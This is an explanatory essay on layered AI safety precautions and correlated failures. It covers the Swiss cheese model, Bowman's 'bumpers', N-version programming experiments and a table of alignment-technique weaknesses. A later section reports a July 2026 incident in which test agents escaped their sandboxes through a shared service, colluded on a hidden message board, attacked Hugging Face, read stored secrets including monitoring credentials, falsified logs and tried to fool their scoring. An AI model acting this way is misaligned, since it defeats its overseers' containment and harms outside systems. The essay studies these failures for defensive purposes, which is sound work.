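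Suppose a company has three precautions that each work 80% of the time and fail independently. If all three guard against the same attack, it gets through 0.8% of the time. If each guards against a different attack and all three attacks occur, at least one gets through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Readers can therefore learn little about a company's safety from a list of its precautions unless they know which harm each one is meant to prevent.

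### What another layer is worth

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers of defence but nobody says what a layer is worth. If layers fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the others no more likely to fail, the chance that they all fail is the product of their separate failure rates:

P(all fail) = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If three layers each fail 20% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. A fourth layer with the same failure rate would lower it to 0.16%.

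*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares one safety technique that fails 1% of the time with a stack of techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures were independent, ten of the weaker techniques would all fail together once in ten billion times. That figure isn't credible for a new technology, because a single condition is likely to defeat several techniques at once.

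Such a condition is a common cause. For example, an intruder with an administrator's password might switch off the network restrictions, the monitor and the automatic shutdown. Let c be the probability of a common cause that defeats every layer. When it is absent, each of three layers fails independently with probability q. The chance that all three fail is then:

P = c + (1 − c)q³

To compare this fairly with the independent case, each layer must still fail 20% of the time overall:

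c + (1 − c)q = 0.2

If c is 5%, q comes to about 15.8% and P to about 5.4%, nearly seven times the figure for independent layers. More than nine in ten of the joint failures come from the common cause. The same two equations give the other results below, with a fourth power in place of the cube for four layers:

| Layers, each failing 20% of the time | Chance of a common cause | Chance that all fail |
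|---|---|---|
| Three | 0% | 0.8% |
| Four | 0% | 0.16% |
| Three | 5% | 5.4% |
| Four | 5% | 5.1% |
| Three | 2.5% | 3.1% |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real company. If the common cause has a 5% chance of occurring, a fourth layer barely helps, and no number of layers could bring the risk below 5%. Halving the chance of the common cause would lower the risk much more. In the example of ten techniques, a 1% chance of a common cause would bring the risk back up to about 1%, no better than the single dependable technique.

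Testing the layers one at a time would not show whether they fail on the same occasions, because each layer fails 20% of the time in every row of the table. Someone has to check this separately, and AI developers have particular reason to do so because *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable.

Precautions are less likely to fail together if they draw on different information. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US health agency AHRQ, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. Hospitals may use a standard way of marking left and right on scans, have the surgeon sign the correct site when meeting the patient, and check the records again in the operating room. If a technician labels a scan wrongly, the records check may miss the mistake, but the surgeon may still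 catch it when meeting the patient, who probably knows which knee hurts.

### The Swiss cheese model

The agency's entry takes its title from the best-known picture of layered defence, which the British psychologist James Reason developed. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his interest in human error to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he put cat food in his teapot. He noticed that the mistake wasn't random, because he had been doing two similar jobs at once. He began collecting his own errors, then those of his wife and students.

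In the 1980s, disasters such as those at Bhopal and Chernobyl shifted attention from individual mistakes to the organisations in which people made them. In 1987, Reason and John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched a model together. Wreathall drew overlapping planes, based on the nuclear industry's practice of defence in depth, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigation bureau, later suggested comparing the model to Swiss cheese.

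*Human error* (Reason, 2000) presented doctors with a version of the Swiss cheese model in which each defence is a slice whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up.

Reason attributed the holes to two sources. Active failures are mistakes or rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, such as the operators at Chernobyl who switched off its safety systems. Latent conditions are weaknesses that earlier decisions by designers or managers left in the system and that may go unnoticed for years. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, the immediate mistake was the crew's, but they were also overworked and under pressure to keep a tight schedule.

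In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) used figures from the nuclear industry to argue that latent conditions deserved more attention. An analysis of 180 reports of significant events found 387 root causes. Operators had initiated only about 8% of them, while most came from maintenance or from decisions by managers. A single management decision may weaken several precautions at once. Understaffing, for instance, can lead technicians to skip repairs and also leave nobody to answer an alarm.

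Reason warned that elaborate layers of defence also make a system harder for its operators to understand. Operators who see only that the final barrier held may not learn that earlier ones failed.

The engineer Nancy Leveson criticised the cheese model for assuming that barriers are independent. That criticism is fair to the picture, which shows separate, unconnected slices, but less fair to Reason's writing about latent conditions. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model as a simple image that people with different expertise can share. Reason said that no experiment could refute it and that he had never meant it as a scientific model that could be tested that way. The model is a good way to start looking for weaknesses, but it can't provide the probabilities for the equations.

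*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that the metaphor describes holes lining up by chance, not deliberate action. This is a harder problem for AI, because a criminal attacking an AI system's safeguards, or a misaligned AI trying to leave its sandbox, will look for the holes.

Repeated attempts make an attacker much more likely to succeed. If three independent layers each let through 20% of attempts, only 0.8% get past all three, but an attacker who can try 100 times without being noticed has about a 55% chance of success. An attacker who can work on one layer at a time and keep each gain needs about five tries per layer on average, or 15 in all. OpenAI's long-running model, which spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, behaved more like this attacker than like a random fault. Layers therefore protect much better if a failed attempt sets off an alarm and somebody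 acts on it.

By 2024, people were applying the Swiss cheese model to AI. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) suggested that developers use several "independent and overlapping" layers of defence. Developers can create overlap fairly easily by adding safeguards, but independence is harder to achieve, especially when one company designs all the safeguards and trains the models that do the checking.

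### Many methods instead of one

Engineers usually make things safe by combining imperfect precautions, though people sometimes discuss alignment as if AI will be disastrous until someone finds a single solution and safe after that. A bridge has safety margins and backup supports so that it stands if one part gives way, even though a large enough force could still destroy it. Computer security specialists have to deal with intelligent attackers, and they too mostly combine imperfect protections. Even a mathematical proof that a program is secure won't stop someone from tricking an employee into handing over a password.

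If alignment is similar, a method may be worth using even if it could fail. It's more useful to ask how much the method lowers the risk relative to the resources it takes, how often it would fail at the same time as the other methods, and whether it covers their weaknesses.

The methods fall into roughly three groups. Alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, are meant to give a system aims that don't lead it to cause harm. Constraints limit what it can do, for example by restricting its memory or computing power. Containment keeps a system with harmful aims from causing harm. Methods from different groups can strengthen one another. For example, a system with less computing power will be worse at getting past its monitors. Some combinations could therefore fail together even less often than the multiplication rule predicts.

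A sufficiently capable misaligned system might defeat every safeguard at once, making its capability a common cause of failure. One answer is that the system wouldn't know exactly which safeguards it faced and couldn't find out without setting off an alarm. That answer has become weaker because developers now publish much about their safeguards and use their own models to attack them. Keeping the details secret would restore some of the advantage, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the safeguards worked. Constraints are a better answer because they reduce the capability that threatens the other safeguards.

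### Bumpers

In 2025 Samuel Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, turned the idea of combining methods into a procedure for developing a model. His essay, *Putting up Bumpers*, is named after the barriers that keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. He was mainly concerned with early AGI systems, about as capable as human experts, which developers would want to use for alignment research. He doubted that anyone would understand alignment well enough by then to know in advance whether a training method would work, so he argued that developers should concentrate on catching a misaligned model and trying again.

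The bumpers are the methods for catching it. According to a summary of *Putting up Bumpers*, those for use before release include:

- red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour;
- interpretability audits, which examine a model's internal workings;
- automated searches for jailbreaks;
- checks that the model behaves consistently;
- detectors for unusual internal activity.

After release, developers would add real-time monitoring, summaries that help people review large numbers of interactions, gradual rollouts, and security limits on what the model can do by itself. Bowman thinks none of these methods is reliable enough alone, but he expects that about half a dozen together, each built to a high standard, would catch any potentially catastrophic misalignment in an early AGI system.

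When a bumper gives a warning, the developer goes through four steps:

1. Staff look for the probable cause by reading training records, testing earlier saved versions of the model or running small experiments.
2. They change the training to remove that cause, so that they don't merely hide the symptom. They might redesign a reward that the model had learned to exploit, or remove badly labelled data.
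3. They rewind the later stages of training as far as necessary and train the model again.
4. They repeat the audits. If the model passes, they release it with monitoring in place. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment is proving so difficult.

Bowman gives a small example from the development of Claude 3.7. Tests of partly trained versions showed that the model was exploiting the way coding tasks were scored. Anthropic adjusted the training, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

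The proposal depends on two assumptions. Developers must be able to detect dangerous misalignment before it does irreparable harm, and existing training methods must be capable of producing an aligned model. Let m be the chance that an attempt at training produces a misaligned model, and e the chance that the audits miss the problem. If the developer retries until a model passes, and the audits never reject an aligned one, then:

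P(accepted model is misaligned) = me / (me + 1 − m)

Suppose the audits miss 5% of misaligned models. If half of all attempts produce a misaligned model, the accepted model has a 4.8% chance of being misaligned. If 90% do, the chance is 31%, even though the audits are just as good, because misaligned models make up a larger share of those that pass. A long run of failures should therefore make a developer less confident in the model that finally passes.

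Retrying can also make the audits less reliable. Each time staff change the training in response to a warning, they favour models that avoid that warning, whether by being aligned or by hiding the problem. If this raised e from 5% to 20% in the case where half of all attempts go wrong, the risk would rise to about 17%. Bowman believes a full set of excellent bumpers might keep working for thousands of rounds, but that a set of only two or three could fail after a handful. He suggests adding new kinds of test late in the process, before the model's training has had a chance to adapt to them.

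The events of 2026 partly support Bowman's approach, since limited use by employees revealed faults in OpenAI's long-running model that the usual tests had missed. But he paid less attention to harm during the audits. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, too early for monitoring of a released model to help, so a developer needs strong containment before it starts testing.

He doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. A system much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get past the bumpers in ways no human tester had imagined. He hopes that by then, aligned systems of roughly human ability will be helping to develop better methods.

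### Preparing for different levels of difficulty

Bowman aimed his proposal mainly at cases where alignment is possible but takes real effort. Alignment might turn out to be easier than that, or practically impossible in the time available. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says the company wants its research to cover a wide range of such scenarios. This uncertainty is a reason to combine several kinds of precaution, since auditing can't produce an aligned model if nobody knows how to make one.

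Suppose there is a 70% chance that alignment is moderately hard and a 30% chance that nobody can achieve it in time. Without further precautions, the risk of catastrophe is 40% in the moderate case and 90% in the other, which makes 55% overall (0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 90%). A developer could consider two precautions:

| Precautions | Risk if alignment is moderately hard | Risk if nobody can achieve it in time | Overall risk |
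|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 90% | 55% |
| Better audits | 10% | 90% | 34% |
| An enforceable plan to halt | 40% | 50% | 43% |
| Both | 10% | 50% | 22% |

The audits lower the overall risk by 21 percentage points and the plan to halt by 12, and together they lower it by 33. The benefits add up because each precaution matters in a different case. Perfect audits without a plan to halt would still leave an overall risk of 27%, all of it from the case in which alignment is out of reach. In reality, a plan to halt would probably help in both cases, so the two benefits would overlap.

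A portfolio of precautions is most useful to people who can't tell how hard alignment will be. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers how a single joint project to build AGI should work, recommends a serious effort to find out. Continued trouble with deception, jailbreaks or models that exploit their rewards would suggest that alignment is hard, while methods that kept working as models grew would suggest that it is easier. If the evidence showed that alignment would not be ready in time, the project could halt before a catastrophe, but it would have to prepare the halt in advance.

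### Survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, apply the Swiss cheese model to humanity's prospects as a whole. They start from the argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. For people to survive, one of those two claims has to be false, and they describe four ways this could happen:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming powerful enough.
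- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do have such goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

They define destruction as extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They consider a period of a few thousand years, so a ban lasting only 50 years would not count as success.

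Any one of these routes is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that the first route fails, then the chance that the next fails given that failure, and so on, and multiply the results. This calculation doesn't assume that the routes are independent, because each probability already takes the earlier failures into account. They give several sets of inputs to show how much the answer can vary:

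| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist gives each route nine times the chance of success that the pessimist does, and so estimates a risk 6,561 times smaller. Someone who thinks each route has between a 5% and a 25% chance of success would put the risk between about 32% and 81%. People with such different estimates can't settle their argument with this method, but they can use it to see which of their assumptions to argue about.

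The philosophers conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose someone is 80% confident that AI will never become extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, that person must also believe that, if AI does become extremely powerful, alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on judgments about events that have never happened. It also depends on which routes are listed. If the moderate optimist added a fifth route with a 50% chance of working, the estimate would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%.

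People also find conditional probabilities hard to estimate. The calculation needs the chance that oversight works after alignment has failed, when people would be overseeing powerful systems with reasons to deceive them, but it is easy to estimate the chance that oversight works in general instead. If the moderate optimist lowered the chance for oversight from 50% to 20% for this reason, the estimate would rise to 10%. Recent progress also affects the inputs. METR's November results show no sign of a technical plateau, and a moderate optimist who ruled one out would have to double the original estimate to 12.5%.

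Work on one route can also weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, no government bans further development, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They think serious accidents are among the more likely ways to bring about a ban, so preventing one may make a ban less likely. They recommend more work on "accident leveraging", which means increasing the chance that an accident or near-accident leads to a ban on dangerous research.

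This is a poor reason to let accidents happen. They would certainly cause harm but might not lead to a ban, and the philosophers accept that many accidents are worth preventing. They also note that a near-accident may be enough, and that the meltdown at Three Mile Island held back nuclear power in the United States although it injured nobody. Developers can prevent the harm and still teach others most of the lesson by reporting what almost went wrong. For example, OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in helped change Amodei's mind about slowing down.

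## When precautions fail for the same reason

A second layer of protection is worth having only if it usually works when the first fails. Having different people build the two layers may not ensure that. Nancy Leveson, who criticised the Swiss cheese model for assuming that barriers fail independently, had helped test that assumption on computer programs in the 1980s.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

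In N-version programming, several people separately write the same program to make software more reliable. All the versions run on the same data, and the system uses the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, two will hardly ever be wrong at once. By the mid-1980s, engineers were using pairs of programs in the wing controls of the Airbus A310 and in Swedish railway signalling, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

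*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted a program only after it passed 200 test cases. They used a different set of cases for each program because a single set might have removed the mistakes that the programs had in common.

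They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully checked reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have been expected to fail together on about 126 of the million cases. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

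A program from Virginia failed on 71 of the million cases. A program from California failed on only 427, but these included all 71, so as a backup it would not have prevented any of the Virginia program's failures.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. The common faults that the researchers analysed first each occurred in programs from both universities, so shared teaching doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem may have been hard for everyone. Testing may also catch one-off slips more easily than misconceptions that many people share.

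Knight and Leveson were cautious about generalizing because they had studied one small problem and most of their programmers had little professional experience. They concluded that N-version programming might still help, but less than the theory predicted. Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of misdescribing it.

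Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. Combining five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs from different tools and in different languages often failed on the same cases. Many made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contained them.

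Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of that 387 came from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Two good programs can outvote a bad one, but they can't correct a mistake they both make, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, that share was below 30%. Using different models helped much more than using different programming languages or prompt wordings.

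These experiments concern writing code rather than guarding an AI system, but they are relevant because developers increasingly use AI for both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that if similar models write, defend and test software, there will be defects that none of them is well placed to notice. It also cites evidence that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it.

Independence is harder to measure when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability such software needs. Two precautions that each fail once in 10,000 attempts should fail together once in 100 million if they are independent, but hardly anyone can run enough trials to check that. The alternative is to work out what would defeat each precaution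 and see whether the same thing would defeat both.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, of the universities of Bochum and Bonn, did this for alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They chose seven:

- Human feedback: people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer.
- AI feedback: another model does the rating, following principles that people have written.
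- Weak-to-strong generalisation: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one learns what the supervisor meant and not its mistakes.
- Debate: two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
- Representation engineering: researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken them.
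- Scientist AI: developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- Iterated amplification: a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, developers train a new system on the combined result, and the process repeats.

They then asked whether each technique would have a non-negligible chance of failing under seven conditions. They had no data on failure rates, so each answer is a judgment based on how the technique works.

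A technique's **safety tax** is the extra money, time or lost performance it involves, which developers may be unwilling to accept. Human feedback also makes products better, so companies would pay for it anyway. Scientist AI would probably be less capable than its rivals for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task. It is unclear how large the tax would be for debate, because AI might be able to replace the human judge most of the time.

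**Capability.** Systems may become extremely capable or improve in sudden jumps. People can't rate answers they don't understand, and a model may be unable to supervise a successor far more capable than itself. Dung and Mai compare a person judging a debate between superintelligent systems to a gorilla judging a debate between people.

A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. It could then give raters the answers they want, and it might fool representation engineering, which developers apply after the model has gained its abilities. But an honest opponent could expose it in a debate.

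AI systems may collude against the people using them. This threatens techniques in which one system judges or trains another, but it doesn't threaten human feedback.

Training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated areas. This is called **emergent misalignment**. Researchers have seen it in models trained with human feedback, and Dung and Mai expect it in models trained with similar methods. Representation engineering might prevent it, because the effect seems to come from recognisable patterns inside the model.

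**Hard judging.** Checking an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it, which would undermine all four techniques that rely on someone's verdict.

**Dangerous generalisation.** A model may behave well in the situations it was trained on and badly elsewhere.

In the table below, "fails" means that Dung and Mai think the condition could defeat the technique, and "holds" means they see no particular reason to expect it to.

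| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard judging | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Holds | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
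| Representation engineering | Holds | Holds | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Holds | Unclear | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation are easy to add because they fit the way companies already train models. For the same reason, they share most of their weaknesses, and five of the seven conditions could defeat all three. Under those five conditions, a company that used all three would have little more protection than if it used one.

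Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better. Debate might expose a deceptive model that representation engineering had missed. Representation engineering doesn't need a judge who can follow the argument, or two AI systems that don't collude. According to the table, only dangerous generalisation could cause both to fail.

This makes the pair promising, but less safe than it may look. Under most of the other conditions, only one of the two would still work, leaving the developer with a single layer. If a model were deceptive and the debaters also colluded, both layers could fail. Neither technique makes the other less expensive to use, and a developer that finds debate too expensive won't have that layer. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system that uses debate, and they call for research on whether the two techniques can be combined.

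Dangerous generalisation threatens six of the seven techniques because each shapes a neural network in a limited range of situations and relies on the result carrying over to new ones. Nobody understands well what makes the result carry over. Scientist AI is the exception because it is meant to have no goals that could go wrong. But it would be a neural network too, and Dung and Mai accept that goal-directed behaviour might emerge in a sufficiently capable system, in which case Scientist AI could have the same problem as the other six.

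The study's text and table disagree in two places. The text says that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists it as prone to neither. The text also counts extreme capability as a weakness of Scientist AI, while the table leaves this unclear. Both discrepancies appear in the 2025 preprint and in the version published in 2026. If the text is right, early deception could defeat five techniques instead of four, and iterated amplification would be a less distinctive alternative than it seems.

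Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness will not necessarily fail at the same time, and the table does not show how likely each condition is. The table also leaves out monitoring, testing and regulation, which may fail for different reasons. It is most useful for deciding what to check before counting two techniques as separate layers of protection.

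### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, intending them to have no contact with one another and no internet access.

Both restrictions depended on a single piece of software, a service that all the agents shared for installing programs and that could itself reach the internet. Some agents found ways to misuse it, first to leave messages for other agents and then to reach outside systems.

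Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and over 90% of them soon took part.

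Most of the trouble began with tasks that had no solution. Agents found ways to produce correct answers without doing the work, but wrongly expected the scoring system to check their methods. They started looking for ways to fool the system, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find clues about how the scoring worked. They divided up the research, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores but would help the group. By pooling their work, they got further than any of them could have alone.

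About 95% of the agents were copies of one internal research model, so nearly all of them had learned the same things in training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the unauthorised communication to training in which agents legitimately worked in teams. The company believes the habit of communicating carried over to situations where it had forbidden contact, an example of dangerous generalisation. Redwood Research suggests that such training may also make agents ready to follow their peers' requests and copy their behaviour, even when those peers are misbehaving.

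In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm a real company's systems. Another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes. The first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, so their shared training did not determine what every copy would do.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* concludes that safety often does not carry over from single agents to groups. If tests on isolated agents show that one in 100 will attack an outside system, a developer would expect about 12 attackers among 1,200 agents that decide independently, and 700 attackers would be practically impossible. But tests on isolated agents can't reveal the danger if agents are much more likely to attack when they see others doing it.

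OpenAI was not using some of its other protections, so they can't be counted as failures. It had switched off safeguards that customers' versions of its models have, to measure what the models could do. It also wasn't running the monitors that read a model's reasoning. OpenAI later estimated that these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for the monitors it had after studying the incident, so it may overstate how well the ones available in July would have worked. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how well the safeguards worked.

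OpenAI had also received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the later security response did not learn what this meant. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity took down the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which incidentally erased the messages, and resumed testing. Within days the agents had a new message board. OpenAI had closed particular gaps, but both restrictions still depended on the same service.

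The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July, but agents then gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Axios reports that they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Access like that could cause both barriers and monitoring to fail.

Even the investigation was not fully independent of the attack. There was far too much material for people to read, so METR relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These copies sometimes adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying, and in one case described a plainly malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. METR found no case of the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed one. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as experiments. The main findings are probably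 sound, because the investigators traced many messages to the agents that wrote them, but METR says it is less sure of the details than it would be for a simpler incident.

### When more layers are the wrong choice

Precautions can also fall short because of how people divide their effort. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, Oscar Delaney (posting as OscarD, 2025) thinks people recommend layers of precautions too readily, though he accepts most of the usual case for them. Several modest precautions can take fewer resources than perfecting one, they make use of people with different skills, and even a barrier that fails may delay an attacker or give a warning.

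His main worry is a capable adversary that looks for the weakest point in every layer. If the adversary is good enough, more layers of the same quality hardly slow it down. A government's hackers could get past any number of ordinary antivirus programs and firewalls, so one very secure barrier would be better. Chris Leong, replying to the post, compared weak layers to a line of six children trying to stop a tank.

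Reason also warned that adding layers makes a system more complex. Every new layer interacts with the others, which gives an attacker more to exploit. The service in the July incident let agents install software, but it also connected sandboxes that were meant to be separate. A protective layer can create a connection like that too, for example if a monitor needs access to every system it watches.

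More layers can also mean less work on each. Delaney thinks an organisation with only one researcher to spare may do better to put that person on a single layer. He also fears that researchers who find alignment too hard will build many minor defences and never attempt the main problem. He would rather have one strong, easily checked argument that a superintelligent AI is aligned than several vague ones. He admits that such arguments are hard to find and that even a strong one may contain an unnoticed mistake, which is a reason to have a second layer.

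A commenter called zeshen answered that safety engineers use defence in depth because even an excellent barrier sometimes fails, and that adding barriers doesn't justify making any of them weaker. Delaney replied that limited budgets force a choice between a few strong barriers and a larger number of weaker ones.

Both are right about different decisions. If a developer already has a good barrier and can afford another, zeshen's advice applies, as long as the new one doesn't add too much complexity. If the money for a new barrier has to come from the old one, the choice depends on how often the two would fail together:

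P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

Suppose the same budget buys one barrier that fails 2% of the time or two that each fail 10% of the time. If the two barriers fail independently, both fail together 1% of the time, and the pair is the better choice. If the second fails in half of the cases in which the first does, both fail together 5% of the time, and the single barrier is better. The options are equal when the second fails in 20% of the cases in which the first does. In Knight and Leveson's worst pair, that share was 100%.

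The share is likely to be high against a very capable AI system, because the ability that gets it past one barrier will often help it past the next. That supports Delaney's preference for at least one barrier strong enough by itself to stop such a system. But nobody yet knows how to build one for superintelligent AI, so for now developers have more to gain from making their imperfect barriers less alike.

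### Making precautions more independent

Knight and Leveson advised against leaving variety to chance. They noted that hardware engineers deliberately look for ways several parts could fail together, and then change the design. An AI developer could list what each precaution depends on, such as a service, a password, a particular model or a manager's approval. A problem with anything listed under two precautions might disable both. In July, the shared installation service would have appeared under both the ban on contact between agents and the ban on internet access.

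One way to keep precautions from failing together is to have them use different information. The agents in the July incident worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but METR saw no sign that they were interested in disguising their reasoning. An investigator who can compare a model's reasoning with its recorded actions, and both with network records the model can't reach, is much harder to fool than one who has only the action log. This helps less if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves well in every respect.

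Using different people also helps, though Knight and Leveson's students worked separately and still shared misconceptions. It matters more that reviewers have different training and that at least some of them lose nothing if a project stops. They should reach their judgments separately, but they must share warnings. At OpenAI, some people saw the message board in May, but what they had seen did not inform the actions of those who responded in July.

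Precautions should also rest on different technical assumptions. Nogueira and colleagues' results suggest that a developer gains more by using another company's model as a monitor than by giving its own model new instructions. Even that may not be enough, since programs written by different companies' models made the same geometrical mistake. A barrier that involves no AI judgment rests on assumptions that differ more. If a computer has no physical connection to the internet, it doesn't matter whether a monitor can be persuaded, although someone has to check that there is no connection.

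Finally, precautions can act at different times. A developer can check a sandbox before a test, watch the agents during it, and search the records afterwards. A later check can catch what an earlier one missed if it doesn't simply accept the earlier result. It also has to come before the harm is done. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security alerts led its staff to the agents' activity, six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off.

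## Estimating how much a precaution changes the odds

A developer that can add only one more precaution needs to know how much each candidate would lower the risk. Even a new monitor that fails independently of all the others may add little if earlier barriers stop nearly everything it would catch.

The estimate should measure counterfactual risk reduction, which is the probability of harm without the precaution minus the probability with it, allowing for how people would actually respond in each case. Those responses can cancel much of the benefit. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 1% chance of causing serious harm in a year. A new monitor would cut this to 0.4% if nothing else changed, but managers who trust the monitor give the agents wider access, which raises the risk to 0.8%. The monitor has then lowered the risk by 0.2 percentage points rather than 0.6. Rivals may also respond,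 by becoming less careful or by copying the precaution.

Without a particular precaution, people would usually still do something to reduce the risk. For example, Anthropic's staff would have fixed some security issues even without the delay to its next training run, so those fixes don't count towards the delay's benefit.

### Absolute and relative reductions

People can describe the same benefit in ways that sound very different. One example comes from *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), for which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT.)

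The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and major economies required companies that make DNA to order to screen their customers and orders.

The safeguards therefore reduce the risk by 0.85 percentage points a year in absolute terms, or 68% in relative terms. They also remove 89% of the risk that AI had added, and a company would probably publicize that figure because it is the largest. All three figures are approximate because they are based on differences between medians.

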